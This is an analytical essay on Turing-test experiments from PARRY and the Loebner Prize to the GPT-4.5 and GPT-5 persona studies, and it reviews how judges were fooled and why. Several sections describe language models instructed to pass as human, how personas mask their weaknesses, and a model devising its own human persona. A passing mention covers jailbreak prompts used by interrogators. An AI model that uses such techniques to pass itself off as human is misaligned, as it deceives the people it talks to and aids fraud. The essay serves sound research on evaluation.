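An interviewer could type anything to PARRY, one sentence at a time. The program searched each sentence for patterns of words and classed it as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. "You belong in a hospital" counted as malevolent, and an offer of help as benevolent. PARRY also kept three values, for fear, anger and mistrust. Insults raised its anger, threats raised its fear, and both raised its mistrust. The program picked a reply from prepared lists, based on these values and the current topic. If it recognised nothing in the sentence, it asked what the interviewer meant, carried on with the old topic or started a new one, as a suspicious person might.

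Before testing their program, Colby, Weber and Hilf (1971) said they would call the simulation a success if psychiatrists using a diagnostic interview could not distinguish its paranoid behaviour from a patient's. This standard is much narrower than requiring that nobody can tell the program from a person.

### The psychiatrists' interviews

*A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation* (Colby, Hilf and colleagues, 1971) describes the main experiment, which the researchers published as a journal article the following year. Eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a hospitalised paranoid patient by teletype, a typewriter linked to a computer. The researchers told the psychiatrists that they would be interviewing patients and that the teletype was there to remove cues such as tone of voice. They did not mention a program because, in their experience, judges who knew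 about one asked questions meant to expose it instead of questions about paranoia.

After each reply, the psychiatrist rated from 0 to 9 how paranoid the reply was and how paranoid the patient seemed overall. Another 33 psychiatrists rated transcripts of the interviews. They also rated an interview with a patient who was not paranoid, and nearly all gave it zeros, so they were not calling everyone paranoid. A member of the team helped PARRY by correcting misspellings in the psychiatrists' messages before the program received them.

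Of the 41 psychiatrists, 15 gave PARRY the higher final rating for paranoia, 20 gave it to the patient and six rated them equally. Colby and colleagues took this near-even split as evidence of a good simulation, but it combines results for two versions of the program. Psychiatrists who saw the strong version, which had delusions about the Mafia, rated it more paranoid than the patient by 11 to 2. Those who saw the weak version, which was merely suspicious, rated it less paranoid by 18 to 4. These opposite differences largely cancelled out in the total. The researchers had wanted the versions to differ, and the ratings show that they could control how paranoid the program seemed, but the ratings are much weaker evidence that either version matched the patients.

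Colby and Hilf (1972) tested whether psychiatrists could spot the machine, which the psychiatrists above had not been asked to do. As described in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients...*, they posted pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists and asked which interview was with the program. Of the 41 who replied, 21 (51%) were right. Since psychiatrists might know too little about computers, the researchers sent the same transcripts to 100 members of a computer scientists' association. Of the 67 who replied, 32 (48%) were right.

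Both results are close to chance, but the samples were small. The 95% confidence interval for psychiatrists runs from about 36% to 67% correct. At the top of that range, d′ would be about 0.6, so psychiatrists in general might have had a modest ability to tell the two apart. The experiment does show that they could not usually do so from a transcript.

### Why expert judges missed the program

The psychiatrists who interviewed PARRY did not know there was a program to find, and only people who could not ask questions knew. The interviewers could also explain PARRY's mistakes as signs of paranoia. When one of them asked "How do you mean?", PARRY replied "Shouldn't I be?", and he remarked that his question hadn't worked too well. When PARRY answered his next question with another question, he called it "a kind of evasiveness about my evasiveness" and said that this was common with paranoia.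 When a later reply did not follow from his question, he suggested that the patient had become too defensive to answer directly.

PARRY's faults were visible, but they looked like symptoms. Three clinicians who tried early versions diagnosed brain damage, because the program's irrelevant replies looked like inattention and poor understanding. They were right that it understood language poorly, and they attributed this to the most likely cause in a human being.

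Colby and Hilf suggested that the ideal judges would be experts in both psychiatry and computer science who conducted the interviews themselves, and said that the 1971 PARRY program would fail such a test.

In 1979 the psychiatrist Jon Heiser, with Colby and two other colleagues, reported a test in which psychiatrists questioned both PARRY and a patient by teletype and then tried to tell them apart. They did no better than chance. Questioning the subject directly is a better test than reading somebody else's interview, because the judge can follow up a suspicious answer. But there were very few judges, and they were still experts in patients rather than programs. The paper's subtitle referred to the limitations of Turing-like tests as measures of a simulation.

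### The version that ignored the question

*Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes* (Colby and Hilf, 1973) reports the most revealing experiment with PARRY. It used a deliberately worse version of the program, which printed PARRY's prepared replies at random, no matter what the interviewer typed. Two psychiatrists interviewed this version, and the researchers sent the transcripts, paired with interviews of real patients, to 200 other psychiatrists. Of the 69 who replied, 34 (49%) correctly identified the program.

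The random version served as a check on whether judges could see a crude fault, and they missed it. PARRY's own pass is therefore poor evidence that it could hold a conversation, because a program whose replies did not depend on the conversation also passed.

Psychiatrists in the same mailing also rated the transcripts for particular symptoms. For thought disorder, again on a scale from 0 to 9, they gave the random version an average of 5.94 and the patients 2.99. They also found the random version more bizarre and worse at understanding language. Their ratings captured plenty of distinguishing information, but it did not help them identify the machine. This readout failure probably occurred because psychiatrists expect disordered speech from some patients, so they do not take it as a sign of a computer.

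PARRY itself was also distinguishable in this way. In a separate mailing, psychiatrists rated it and the patients on twelve symptoms, and the averages differed significantly on seven. PARRY seemed angrier, more suspicious and more disordered than the patients, but less deluded. Colby and Hilf concluded that asking which interview was with the machine was too coarse a test, and that developers could use ratings to identify what to improve.

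### Weizenbaum's typewriter and Colby's reply

Joseph Weizenbaum, who had written the early chatbot ELIZA, responded in 1974 with a parody. He announced a model of infantile autism that responded exactly as he said an autistic patient does, "that is, not at all". He wrote that it ran on "a plain typewriter not connected to a computer at all". His picture of autism was a caricature, but his argument does not depend on it. If the simulated condition consists of failing to respond, a machine can match it without any of the processes that cause it in people.

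Colby answered criticisms of this kind in *Ten Criticisms of PARRY* (1975). He agreed that similar behaviour does not prove similar mechanisms. He described his program as a model of being paranoid, being a patient and being a person, and admitted that it failed at the third because it contained too little knowledge. He did not want to defend the question "which is person and which is machine?", which he thought undemanding because judges would accept almost anything typed over a teletype as human.

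Colby used the random version to answer the charge that PARRY's results came entirely from its prepared paranoid remarks. That version used the same remarks but scored 5.94 for thought disorder, compared with PARRY's 3.78. PARRY's rules for choosing a reply, which a silent typewriter lacks, therefore made a difference that psychiatrists could see.

This is a fair answer to the claim that PARRY was no better than a typewriter. But it relies entirely on the ratings, because the random version did just as well as PARRY when judges had to identify the machine. Even the ratings give PARRY limited support, because the difference between PARRY and the random version on failure to understand language was not statistically significant. Colby reported that a later version scored 5.48 out of 9 for understanding language, up from 5.25, while patients scored 7.42.

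The experiments support only the conclusion that a psychiatrist who interviewed PARRY without suspecting a program would usually accept it as a paranoid patient, and that colleagues who read the transcript could not tell it from a real patient. The experiments don't show that PARRY could do what a patient does in conversation.

### The 1991 Loebner contest

Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, founded the Loebner Prize as an annual public contest for the most human-like program. The first contest took place at Boston's Computer Museum in November 1991. Shieber (1994), one of the referees, describes it in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*.

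The organisers thought no program had any chance in an unrestricted test, so they added two rules. The judges had to keep to one topic for each program or hidden human, and they had to talk naturally, without "trickery or guile". The organisers recruited the ten judges through a newspaper advertisement and chose people with no special expertise in computer science.

Daniel Dennett chaired the Loebner Prize committee. His defence of the Turing test depended on judges being free to ask anything, and he had warned in 1985 that restricting the questions often leads people to overestimate computers drastically.

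Six programs took part and, after equipment trouble, only two human players, whom the organisers called confederates. The judges had about seven minutes with each partner instead of the planned fifteen. They ranked all eight partners from least to most human-like, then drew a line between those they believed were machines and those they believed were people. On average, they ranked both humans above all six programs.

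The highest-ranked program, by Joseph Weintraub, nevertheless persuaded five of the ten judges that it was human. Its topic was whimsical conversation, and it worked largely by repeating the judge's words. When one judge said she was ready for some fun and asked for a joke, it asked why she needed to tell it that she was ready for some fun. Shieber calls this strategy "PARRY's finesse". Judges can mistake a whimsical program's irrelevant answers for jokes, just as they can mistake PARRY's for symptoms of paranoia.

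When asked at a press conference how he would have unmasked his own program, Weintraub could not immediately think of a method the rules allowed. He first said he would type gibberish and see whether the program repeated it later, but Shieber pointed out that this counted as trickery. He then suggested asking the same question several times, which was also against the rules.

According to Shieber, it was widely recognised that computer experts could easily tell the programs from the people. They recognised tricks they knew from ELIZA. Nobody measured how much better they would have done than the official judges, but they were the people most likely to notice the programs' faults, and the contest had excluded them as well as banning the questions most likely to trigger those faults.

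### Shieber's critique and Loebner's answer

Shieber argued that the contest had no clear purpose, that its design prevented any useful outcome, and that holding it made no sense given the technology of the time. He thought Weintraub fully deserved to win but saw the victory as the clever use of a loophole. The topic alone made the entry unfalsifiable, since even a senseless reply could count as whimsical.

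He also found a flaw in the scoring. The judges knew that at least two of their partners were human, and after the equipment trouble exactly two were. A judge who mistook one of them for a machine therefore had to label at least one machine as human to reach two. Robert Epstein, who organised the contest, replied that this could have forced an error in only two cases.

Loebner replied to Shieber that nobody had formally tried Turing's test before and that this alone justified the contest, which had also brought the test to a wide public. This gives the contest a purpose but does not answer the objection that the rules protected the programs. The organisers dropped the restriction on topics in 1995.

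The prize continued until 2019, with rules that changed from year to year. In the 2008 final, judges had five minutes to question a program and a human side by side, and the winner, Elbot, fooled three of the twelve judges. Later contests allowed 25 minutes. Loebner also offered $25,000 for a program that judges could not distinguish from a person, but nobody ever won it. The annual prize was much easier to win because Loebner insisted on awarding it every year to the best entry, with no minimum standard for how human it had to seem.

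### When judges take people for machines

Cynthia Clay, one of the two humans in the 1991 contest, talked about Shakespeare. Shieber counted three judges who decided that she was a computer, and Epstein counted two. At least one of these judges reasoned that no human would know that much about Shakespeare.

Researchers later named this kind of mistake the confederate effect. It happened to others besides Clay. At the 2003 contest at the University of Surrey, each of the two human players got the rating "definitely a machine" from two judges.

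Judges in a Turing test can mistake a person for a machine for several reasons. They know they are looking for a machine, so they may treat any oddity as a sign of one. They may also underestimate what people can do. A Shakespeare scholar on the 1991 jury would probably have seen that a person could know as much as Clay did, so a domain expert can prevent false fails as well as false passes. And some people don't talk as a judge expects. Colby and colleagues found in informal experiments that when a person joked around or ignored the usual rules of conversation, ordinary judges could not distinguish him from a program with a limited grasp of language.

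The effect changes how one should read a program's score, because whether a program does as well as a person can depend a good deal on which person the organisers choose. In 1991 the judges made 60 decisions about programs and got eight wrong, or 13%. They made 20 about humans and, by Shieber's count, got three wrong, or 15%, so they were fairly good at the task overall and had no strong leaning towards either answer. But Weintraub's program convinced five judges that it was human and Clay convinced seven, a difference that could easily be chance with ten judges. Compared only with Clay, the program would look close to human, but the other human, Lisette Gozo, who discussed women's clothing, was named the most human participant.

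### Eugene Goostman

The best-known claim of a Turing test pass before modern language models came from an event at the Royal Society in London on 7 June 2014. Kevin Warwick of the University of Reading organised it for the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death. The thirty judges included a professor of artificial intelligence, a member of the House of Lords and a television actor. Each judge questioned five chatbots in turn, talking to a hidden human at the same time as each chatbot, in conversations that lasted five minutes. Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that three programmers began developing in Saint Petersburg in 2001, convinced 33% of the judges that it was human.

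Warwick announced that Eugene Goostman was the first machine to pass the Turing test. He took his 30% pass mark from Turing's forecast about the average interrogator, which Turing had not offered as a pass mark. The result was also not clearly above 30%. If the chatbot convinced ten of thirty judges, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 19% to 51%. It had scored 29% at a similar event two years earlier.

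Other programs had cleared 30% before Eugene Goostman. Weintraub's program convinced half its judges in 1991, and at a festival in India in 2011, a version of the chatbot Cleverbot was judged human in 59% of 1,334 votes, most of them from the audience. Warwick defended his event by arguing that it had independent verification, more simultaneous comparisons than earlier events and no restrictions on topic. Lifting the topic restrictions was an improvement on the 1991 rules, but a judge with five minutes for two conversations had little time to use that freedom.

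Goostman's character was a 13-year-old boy from Odesa with a pet guinea pig and a father who was a gynaecologist. Vladimir Veselov, one of the programmers, explained that a boy of that age would know some things but not everything. The character's nationality also excused his poor English. A judge who got a silly answer to a question about history or economics learned very little, because a real boy might have given one too. Researchers later gave GPT-4.5 a persona as well, though that system had far fewer weaknesses to disguise.

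An example with invented figures shows how much such an excuse can help a chatbot. Suppose the chatbot answers 40% of questions badly and a judge would normally hold half of those answers against it. Each question then has a 20% chance of exposing it, and it has about a 17% chance of going undetected through eight questions. If the judge excuses three-quarters of the exposing answers because of the persona, the chance of exposure per question falls to 5%, and the chance of going undetected rises to 66%, even though the chatbot's answers are no better.

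The excuse works only for certain questions. Later that month the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published a conversation in which he asked Goostman whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger. It replied that it couldn't choose right now. Asked how many legs a camel has, it answered "something between 2 and 4", perhaps three. It gave a millipede two legs, with a joke about Chernobyl mutants, and repeated its camel answer for an ant. An ordinary 13-year-old would know that a mountain is bigger than a shoebox, whatever language they spoke. Aaronson's questions needed no specialist knowledge, but he chose them because a chatbot would probably get them wrong and a child would not.

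The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus similarly thought that the program's wit might easily fool an untrained judge, but that anyone who knew how such programs work would find its constant changes of subject obvious, and even irritating.

A fair test of the persona would compare the chatbot with real 13-year-olds writing in a second language, much as Colby's group compared PARRY with paranoid patients. Colby and colleagues also quote a more demanding proposal by the psychologist Robert Abelson, which was to measure how often judges could tell two kinds of people apart, then replace one kind with a program and see whether the figure changed. For Goostman, judges would first try to distinguish Ukrainian children from, say, English adults, then the chatbot from the same adults. If they found the chatbot either more or less childlike than the real children, the persona would have failed as an imitation,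 even if it had convinced many people that it was human.

Without such a comparison, the 2014 result shows only that about a third of a mixed panel accepted the program as human after a few minutes of divided attention. It gives little reason to think the program could converse as well as a 13-year-old, and the program's answers to the questions about the camel and the ant are good evidence that it couldn't.

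## GPT-4.5 and the three-party Turing test

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran Turing tests of several language models with hundreds of participants. They used an old chatbot as a control and registered their hypotheses in advance. In their best-known result, people who chatted with a human and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 side by side picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. The judges were students and paid online workers, and the researchers had chosen the model's instructions for their success in earlier games.

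### The two-party test of GPT-4

Jones and Bergen had begun with two-party tests. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), each participant spent five minutes with one partner, either a person or a program. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, and ELIZA 22%. According to *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025), participants judged real people to be human 67% of the time, and the pass mark was 50%.

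GPT-4 passed by that standard, but the paper's title is too strong. The formula for judgements of one item at a time gives

d′ = z(0.67) − z(0.54) = 0.44 − 0.10 = 0.34,

so participants could tell GPT-4 from people, though only slightly. For ELIZA, d′ was about 1.2. A mark of 50% has no special meaning in a two-party test, because the result depends on response bias. In a three-party test the judge has to reject one of the two partners, so a machine that judges can't separate from the human will win half its games.

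### The three-party experiment

Jones and Bergen first reported the three-party results in a preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Their journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), added a longer replication.

The researchers recruited 126 psychology students with an average age of 21, and 158 people with an average age of 39 from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human being questioned. Interrogators had a chat window for each partner and up to five minutes to decide which one was human. A typical conversation contained eight messages, so an interrogator could ask each partner only about four questions. After exclusions, the researchers had 1,023 games to analyse.

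The machines were GPT-4.5, OpenAI's older GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B and ELIZA. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa played some games with instructions to adopt a persona and others with only brief instructions. The table shows how often interrogators picked each machine as the human. The last column gives d′ for the combined figures, calculated with the three-party formula, d′ = √2 · z(proportion correct).

| Machine | Win rate with students | Win rate with online workers | Combined win rate | d′ |
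|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | −0.87 |
| LLaMa, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | −0.21 |
| LLaMa, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | 0.51 |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | 1.1 |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 did significantly better than 50% in both groups. LLaMa did so only with the online workers, and its 45% with students was consistent with guessing. Without the persona, both models did significantly worse than 50% with students. Their results with online workers did not differ significantly from chance, but each model played fewer than 80 games, so a modest ability to detect the models could easily have gone unnoticed.

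The control machines are a strength of this experiment. The psychiatrists missed the random version of PARRY, but these interrogators caught ELIZA, a crude machine, in 77% of games. They also caught GPT-4o, a fluent modern model, in 79%, so boredom and lack of time can't explain why they missed GPT-4.5.

Still, some interrogators judged ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, to be the human instead of the actual person. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, take this as a sign of a problem with the test environment. Some participants may well have been careless, but Jones and Bergen found that many had reasons. One thought ELIZA was too rude to be an AI, and another thought it was sarcastic. They knew how modern chatbots behave, and ELIZA behaved differently.

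Turing forecast that interrogators would be right at most 70% of the time. They were right 64% of the time against GPT-4.5 without the persona, so even that version met his threshold, about 25 years later than he expected.

### Judges who do worse than chance

When GPT-4.5 had its persona, interrogators found the human in only 27% of games. The calculation is

d′ = √2 · z(0.27) = 1.41 × (−0.61) ≈ −0.87.

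Interrogators therefore told the two partners apart about as well as someone who is right 73% of the time, but they usually labelled GPT-4.5 as the human. Something in GPT-4.5's messages differed from what people wrote, and interrogators took it as a sign that the writer was human. This was a readout failure, in Zhao and colleagues' terms.

An interrogator who reversed every choice would have been right 73% of the time against GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt. Interrogators could not have known to do this, because the researchers gave them no feedback between rounds, and reversal would have failed badly against ELIZA. A judge can correct for a misleading cue only after learning which machine it points to, and a developer can remove the cue by rewriting the persona.

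Strictly speaking, then, GPT-4.5 was not indistinguishable from the humans. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem. If two people competed, one might win most of the games because of their personality or writing style. In the 1991 Loebner contest, for example, judges found Lisette Gozo more human than Cynthia Clay. On this view, GPT-4.5 imitated an unusually convincing person.

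That reply is reasonable, and researchers could test it by having pairs of people compete while the interrogator believes that one of them is a machine. GPT-4.5's score is within the human range if some individuals win 73% of their games, but if nobody gets much beyond 60%, the score alone identifies it as a machine. The human players also had no persona to follow. Jones and Bergen suggest they might have done equally well if told to role-play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

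Rahimov and colleagues argue that a machine should never outperform humans in a Turing test, and that judges scoring below 50% shows the experimenters did something wrong. This doesn't follow, because if most people share a false belief about how machines write, they will do worse than chance even in a careful experiment.

Some interrogators may also have been much better than the average, like the skilled tenth in the earlier example. If a tenth of them could identify the human 95% of the time and the rest about 19% of the time, the average would still be 27%. The data can't rule this out because no interrogator met GPT-4.5 with its persona more than once.

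### How the researchers chose the persona

The brief instructions told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. They also supplied the rules, recent news and, for games with students, details of the psychology courses on offer. The persona instructions also told the model to play a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Temtsin and colleagues had noticed that a similar persona in the two-party study closely resembled Eugene Goostman, the chatbot presented as a 13-year-old.

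Jones and Bergen had tried out five sets of instructions and seven language models on visitors to their public website, turingtest.live, then kept the persona and the two models that did best. GPT-4.5 with the persona is therefore a test-tuned system, fitted to short text chats with people who know they are playing this game.

Selection of this kind can inflate a score, because the best of many candidates has usually had some luck. This affects the trials on the website but not the 73%, which comes from new games with new participants. Because of the selection, though, the 73% shows only that GPT-4.5 can pass with a persona that researchers found by trial and error. GPT-4.5 scored 36% with the brief instructions, so not every sensible set of instructions is enough for it to pass.

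Jones and Bergen argue that their result is still a real pass. Every AI system needs some instructions or programming, and ELIZA's behaviour comes entirely from rules a human wrote. A language model with no instructions would fail for a trivial reason, such as admitting it is an AI. Developers could also train a model to behave this way without instructions, and Jones and Bergen don't think this would change the conclusion.

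The reply works if the claim is about the whole system, including its instructions. Under Harding and Sharadin's generous definition, GPT-4.5 has the ability because it succeeds reliably under some set of conditions. Somebody worried about fraud should use that definition, because a fraudster will look for a persona that works. But the researchers deserve some of the credit for working out how to seem human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen grants that the models may be worse at figuring out what it takes to appear human than at doing it.

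GPT-4.5 won 36% of the time without the persona and 73% with it, although its knowledge and reasoning ability were the same in both conditions. The persona changed the model's manner, and interrogators responded to it, so the test result depends partly on manner.

Jones and Bergen deny that manner alone explains a win. They argue that a machine may fail for superficial reasons, but that to win it must seem more human than a real person, which takes more than tricks. One way to test this is to give a persona to a much weaker model, as Rahimov and colleagues did with Llama 3.2 1B. That model has about one four-hundredth as many parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) as the LLaMa model above. Their testers still identified it as the machine in 71% of three-party games. The two studies differed in other ways, but the result suggests that a persona works only if the model is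 good enough to sustain it.

### What interrogators asked

Most of these interrogators did not probe hard, although Dennett's defence of the Turing test assumed that judges would. In 61% of games they made small talk, such as asking about a partner's day or job, and in 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences (the categories overlap). In 19% they asked outright whether a partner was human. Only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning, like Turing's own examples about chess, arithmetic and poetry.

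Asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least effective approaches. Jones and Bergen suggest that models can easily imitate someone who has fallen in love or felt the wind on their face because their training text contains many descriptions of such experiences. French had expected a machine that had not lived a human life to fail on these subjects, but his own example questions were stranger, and few interrogators asked anything like them.

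Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something bizarre, like random letters, or tried to make the model abandon its instructions with a "jailbreak", such as an order to ignore everything it was told before. These approaches were rare, and the accuracy may have come from the skill of the interrogators who chose them rather than from the approaches themselves. An experiment that assigned approaches at random could separate these explanations. The organisers of the 1991 Loebner contest would have banned both approaches as trickery.

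The reasons people gave for their verdicts also had little to do with intelligence. People most often cited style (27%), such as a typo, or the flow of the conversation (23%). Verdicts tended to be more accurate when people based them on how directly a partner handled questions, or on a partner's ignorance of something an AI should know. Turing expected that a machine might have to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, but a language model also has to hide much of its other knowledge.

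Students were better interrogators than online workers. They asked more questions about logic and mathematics, but this doesn't fully explain their advantage, because they did better with all but one of the approaches the researchers compared. They were also questioning fellow students, so they could ask about campus slang or where to get lunch. Even so, they picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human, over another student, in 69% of games.

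### Knowing about AI and being an expert

After the last round, participants rated how much they knew about language models and how often they used chatbots. Neither these ratings nor age predicted accuracy consistently across the two groups. In the student group, people who thought they had done well usually had, but this wasn't true of the online workers. Jones and Bergen conclude that the ability to spot a machine is fairly evenly spread in the population.

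This is good evidence about ordinary differences in familiarity but weak evidence about experts. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may give herself the top rating without ever having tried to tell its writing from a human's. Experts are also rare in samples like this. If one participant in twenty had been an expert, there would have been about 14 experts, who together could have played at most 14 games against GPT-4.5 with its persona. In such a small group, a large advantage could go undetected.

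Jones and Bergen suggest that later studies recruit experts in AI or psychology to find out whether anyone can reliably tell people from machines. They also suggest paying for correct answers and letting judges practise with feedback. Practice would be particularly informative because interrogators with a d′ of −0.87 may only need to learn that they are mistaking machines for people and people for machines.

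Rahimov and colleagues also compared people by their self-reported experience with AI. In one condition, those who called themselves advanced did worse than those who called themselves intermediate. The groups were small, and the comparison relied on people's assessments of themselves, as Jones and Bergen's survey did.

A test among rock climbers came closer to using domain experts. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) describe it as part of a line of sociological research on whether an outsider can pass as a member of a group. The language model's answers got the facts and slang of climbing right but were unconvincing about fear and the discipline of training, a weakness that a judge who had never climbed might have missed.

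### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Five minutes is not long to question two witnesses at once, so Jones and Bergen ran a third experiment with games that lasted exactly 15 minutes. In this experiment, 205 new participants from Prolific played 396 games. A typical conversation had 22 messages, almost three times as many as before. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers tested GPT-5 with the same persona instead.

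Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. GPT-5's result was only just distinguishable from 50% after a correction for multiple tests, and LLaMa's was not distinguishable from 50%. The corresponding d′ values are about −0.33 for GPT-5, −0.20 for LLaMa and 1.4 for ELIZA.

GPT-5's 59% was 17 points below the 76% that GPT-4.5 had achieved with online workers, but both the model and the time allowed had changed, so the gap doesn't show how much the extra time helped interrogators. LLaMa allows a better comparison because the model, the persona and the source of participants stayed the same. Its win rate fell from 65% to 56%, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Each fall could be chance, but both would be expected if the extra time helped a little.

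The earlier model of probing predicts a much larger effect if the questions are good. If each question has a 10% chance of exposing the machine, asking 11 questions instead of four lowers its chance of going undetected from 66% to 31%. LLaMa's modest decline suggests that most of the additional questions were much less likely to expose it or repeated the same kind of probe. Interrogators who make small talk for five minutes may keep doing so when they have fifteen.

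### Tests under other conditions

Other researchers have used different time limits, incentives and languages. Their results range from almost perfect detection to guessing.

| Study | Machine | Length of game | Games | Judges who found the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5, persona | Up to 5 minutes | 254 | 27% |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-5, persona | 15 minutes | 150 | 41% |
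| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | No limit | 37 | 97% |
| Restrepo Echavarría | ChatGPT-4 | About 7 minutes | 10 | 90% |
| Rahimov and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B, persona | 5 minutes | 31 | 71% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | GPT-5.2, persona | No limit | 36 | 47% |

Temtsin and colleagues tried to follow Turing's 1950 instructions closely. They set no time limit, and interrogators took a median of 12 minutes to decide. They also ran Turing's original game, with a man and a woman, and compared the machine's results with it. Interrogators identified the man in 16 of 37 games (43%), which is consistent with guessing, but they identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37.

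These interrogators were not AI experts. Following Turing's remark about the jury, the researchers excluded people from the computer science and philosophy departments, and most participants studied psychology or engineering. So average judges can identify a language model almost every time under some conditions.

Rahimov and colleagues attribute this result to the longer conversations. But Temtsin and colleagues found that a game's length had no significant effect on whether the interrogator was right. The model was older than GPT-4.5, and its instructions were less suited to the task. The instructions called for formal language and frequent grammatical errors, whereas the San Diego persona used slang. GPT-4o without a persona had already lost 79% of its five-minute games, so the model and instructions could account for much of the difference.

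Ricardo Restrepo Echavarría ran ten tests of ChatGPT-4 over WhatsApp, and interrogators identified the machine in nine. They said it gave itself away by answering more intelligently than the human. Interrogators who guessed would be right in nine or more of ten tests only about 1% of the time, but with so few tests the true identification rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, objects that the data are too limited and the criteria too rigid to conclude that ChatGPT-4 fails. Giunti also defends both the two-party and the three-party test as valid.

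Rahimov and colleagues gave the same small model an easy test and a harder one. In the easy test, participants chatted with a single partner for two minutes. In the harder one, they had to pass a short quiz on the instructions before chatting with a human and the machine in parallel for five minutes. The tester and the human partner each earned $0.50 for taking part and another $0.50 if the tester chose correctly, so both had a reason to expose the machine.

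Accuracy rose from 44% in the easy test to 71% in the harder one when the model had a persona, and from 68% to 93% when it didn't. Because both tests used the same model, these figures are more useful than comparisons between separate studies. But the researchers changed the format, time, pay and instructions at once, so it is unclear which changes mattered.

The two accuracy figures also measure different things. In the easy test the partner was always the machine, so accuracy mixes the participants' ability with their response bias. The harder test avoids this problem, and its 71% corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.8.

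Segersven and Henttonen expected a model to do worse in Finnish than in English, because it has less Finnish text to learn from and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. In May 2026 they ran 36 games in Finnish with GPT-5.2. Each judge sent questions to a human and to the model and saw both answers together. Games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Seventeen judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

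The researchers described the experiment to GPT-5.2 and asked it to suggest a persona, rather than writing one themselves. It proposed a Finn aged 18 to 35 who writes casually, forgets details, sometimes dodges a question and avoids lists and balanced arguments. This is some evidence against Bergen's suggestion that models can't work out how to seem human, at least for a newer model. But GPT-5.2 may have learned from published accounts of earlier Turing tests. The researchers also told it to match the length of the human's answer, which removed one possible clue.

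The model passed by the standard Segersven and Henttonen had registered, because the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. This standard is easier to meet in a small study. If judges could identify the human 65% of the time, a study of 36 games would find a significant difference from chance only about one time in three. The study also had no weak chatbot as a control.

In the Finnish study, judges cited colloquial language as a sign of a human in 23 rounds of questions. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times. One judge asked both partners what advice they would give their ten-year-old selves. One answer recommended buying Bitcoin at 18, and the other had a missing comma and a colloquial verb form. The judge thought the second answer was the human's, but it came from the model.

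In earlier games where one human imitated another, language was the most reliable clue because outsiders got the local idiom wrong. GPT-5.2 reproduced the idiom well, but judges still relied on that clue. Segersven and Henttonen's study shows how interrogators can do worse than chance even when the experiment is sound. GPT-4.5's slang may have misled the San Diego interrogators in the same way. Judges who looked for known weaknesses of language models did somewhat better than chance, but there were only 24 such rounds and the effect fell just short of statistical significance.

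None of these studies can establish on its own why GPT-4.5 passed and GPT-4-Turbo failed, because the model, its instructions and the judges all changed at once. A controlled comparison would keep the model and persona fixed and randomly assign judges to a short or long test, with or without payment. Measuring the effect of expertise would also require experts and laypeople to judge the same system under the same rules.

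### Stricter versions of the test

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Large language models pass the Turing test* thought it was too early to say that AI had passed, and wanted further conditions met first. Stricter conditions existed long before GPT-4.5. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029, and they agreed on detailed rules.

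Their test has three judges and four candidates, one machine and three humans. Each judge interviews each candidate by text for two hours. The machine has to persuade at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates by how human they seem, and the machine's median rank must equal or exceed those of at least two of the humans. The ranking stops the machine from winning merely because the judges called everybody human.

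Two-hour interviews leave far more room for follow-up questions than a five-minute game, but with only three judges, a machine could pass by luck. If it has a 20% chance of persuading each judge, and the judges decide independently, it will persuade at least two of them about 10% of the time. The ranking makes a lucky pass less likely, but a developer who could enter repeatedly would have a fair chance of getting one.

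Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, includes a two-hour adversarial Turing test among its criteria for general AI. Participants can exchange images and audio as well as text. Judges must try to unmask the machine and must ask interesting, difficult questions that favour the human participants. These rules discourage the small talk that dominated the San Diego games. At the pace of the 15-minute replication, two hours would allow nearly 90 questions to each partner. But the rules accept a single successful demonstration, so the outcome would depend heavily on how good those judges were.

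Another proposal is to select judges by their record. Rahimov and colleagues want testers with experience in detecting language models, and organisers could check for this skill with qualifying games. Suppose they admit only candidates who identify the human in at least nine of ten games. About 91% of candidates who are right 95% of the time would qualify, but only about 1% of those who guess. If one candidate in ten had the skill and the rest guessed, about nine in ten of those who qualified would have it.

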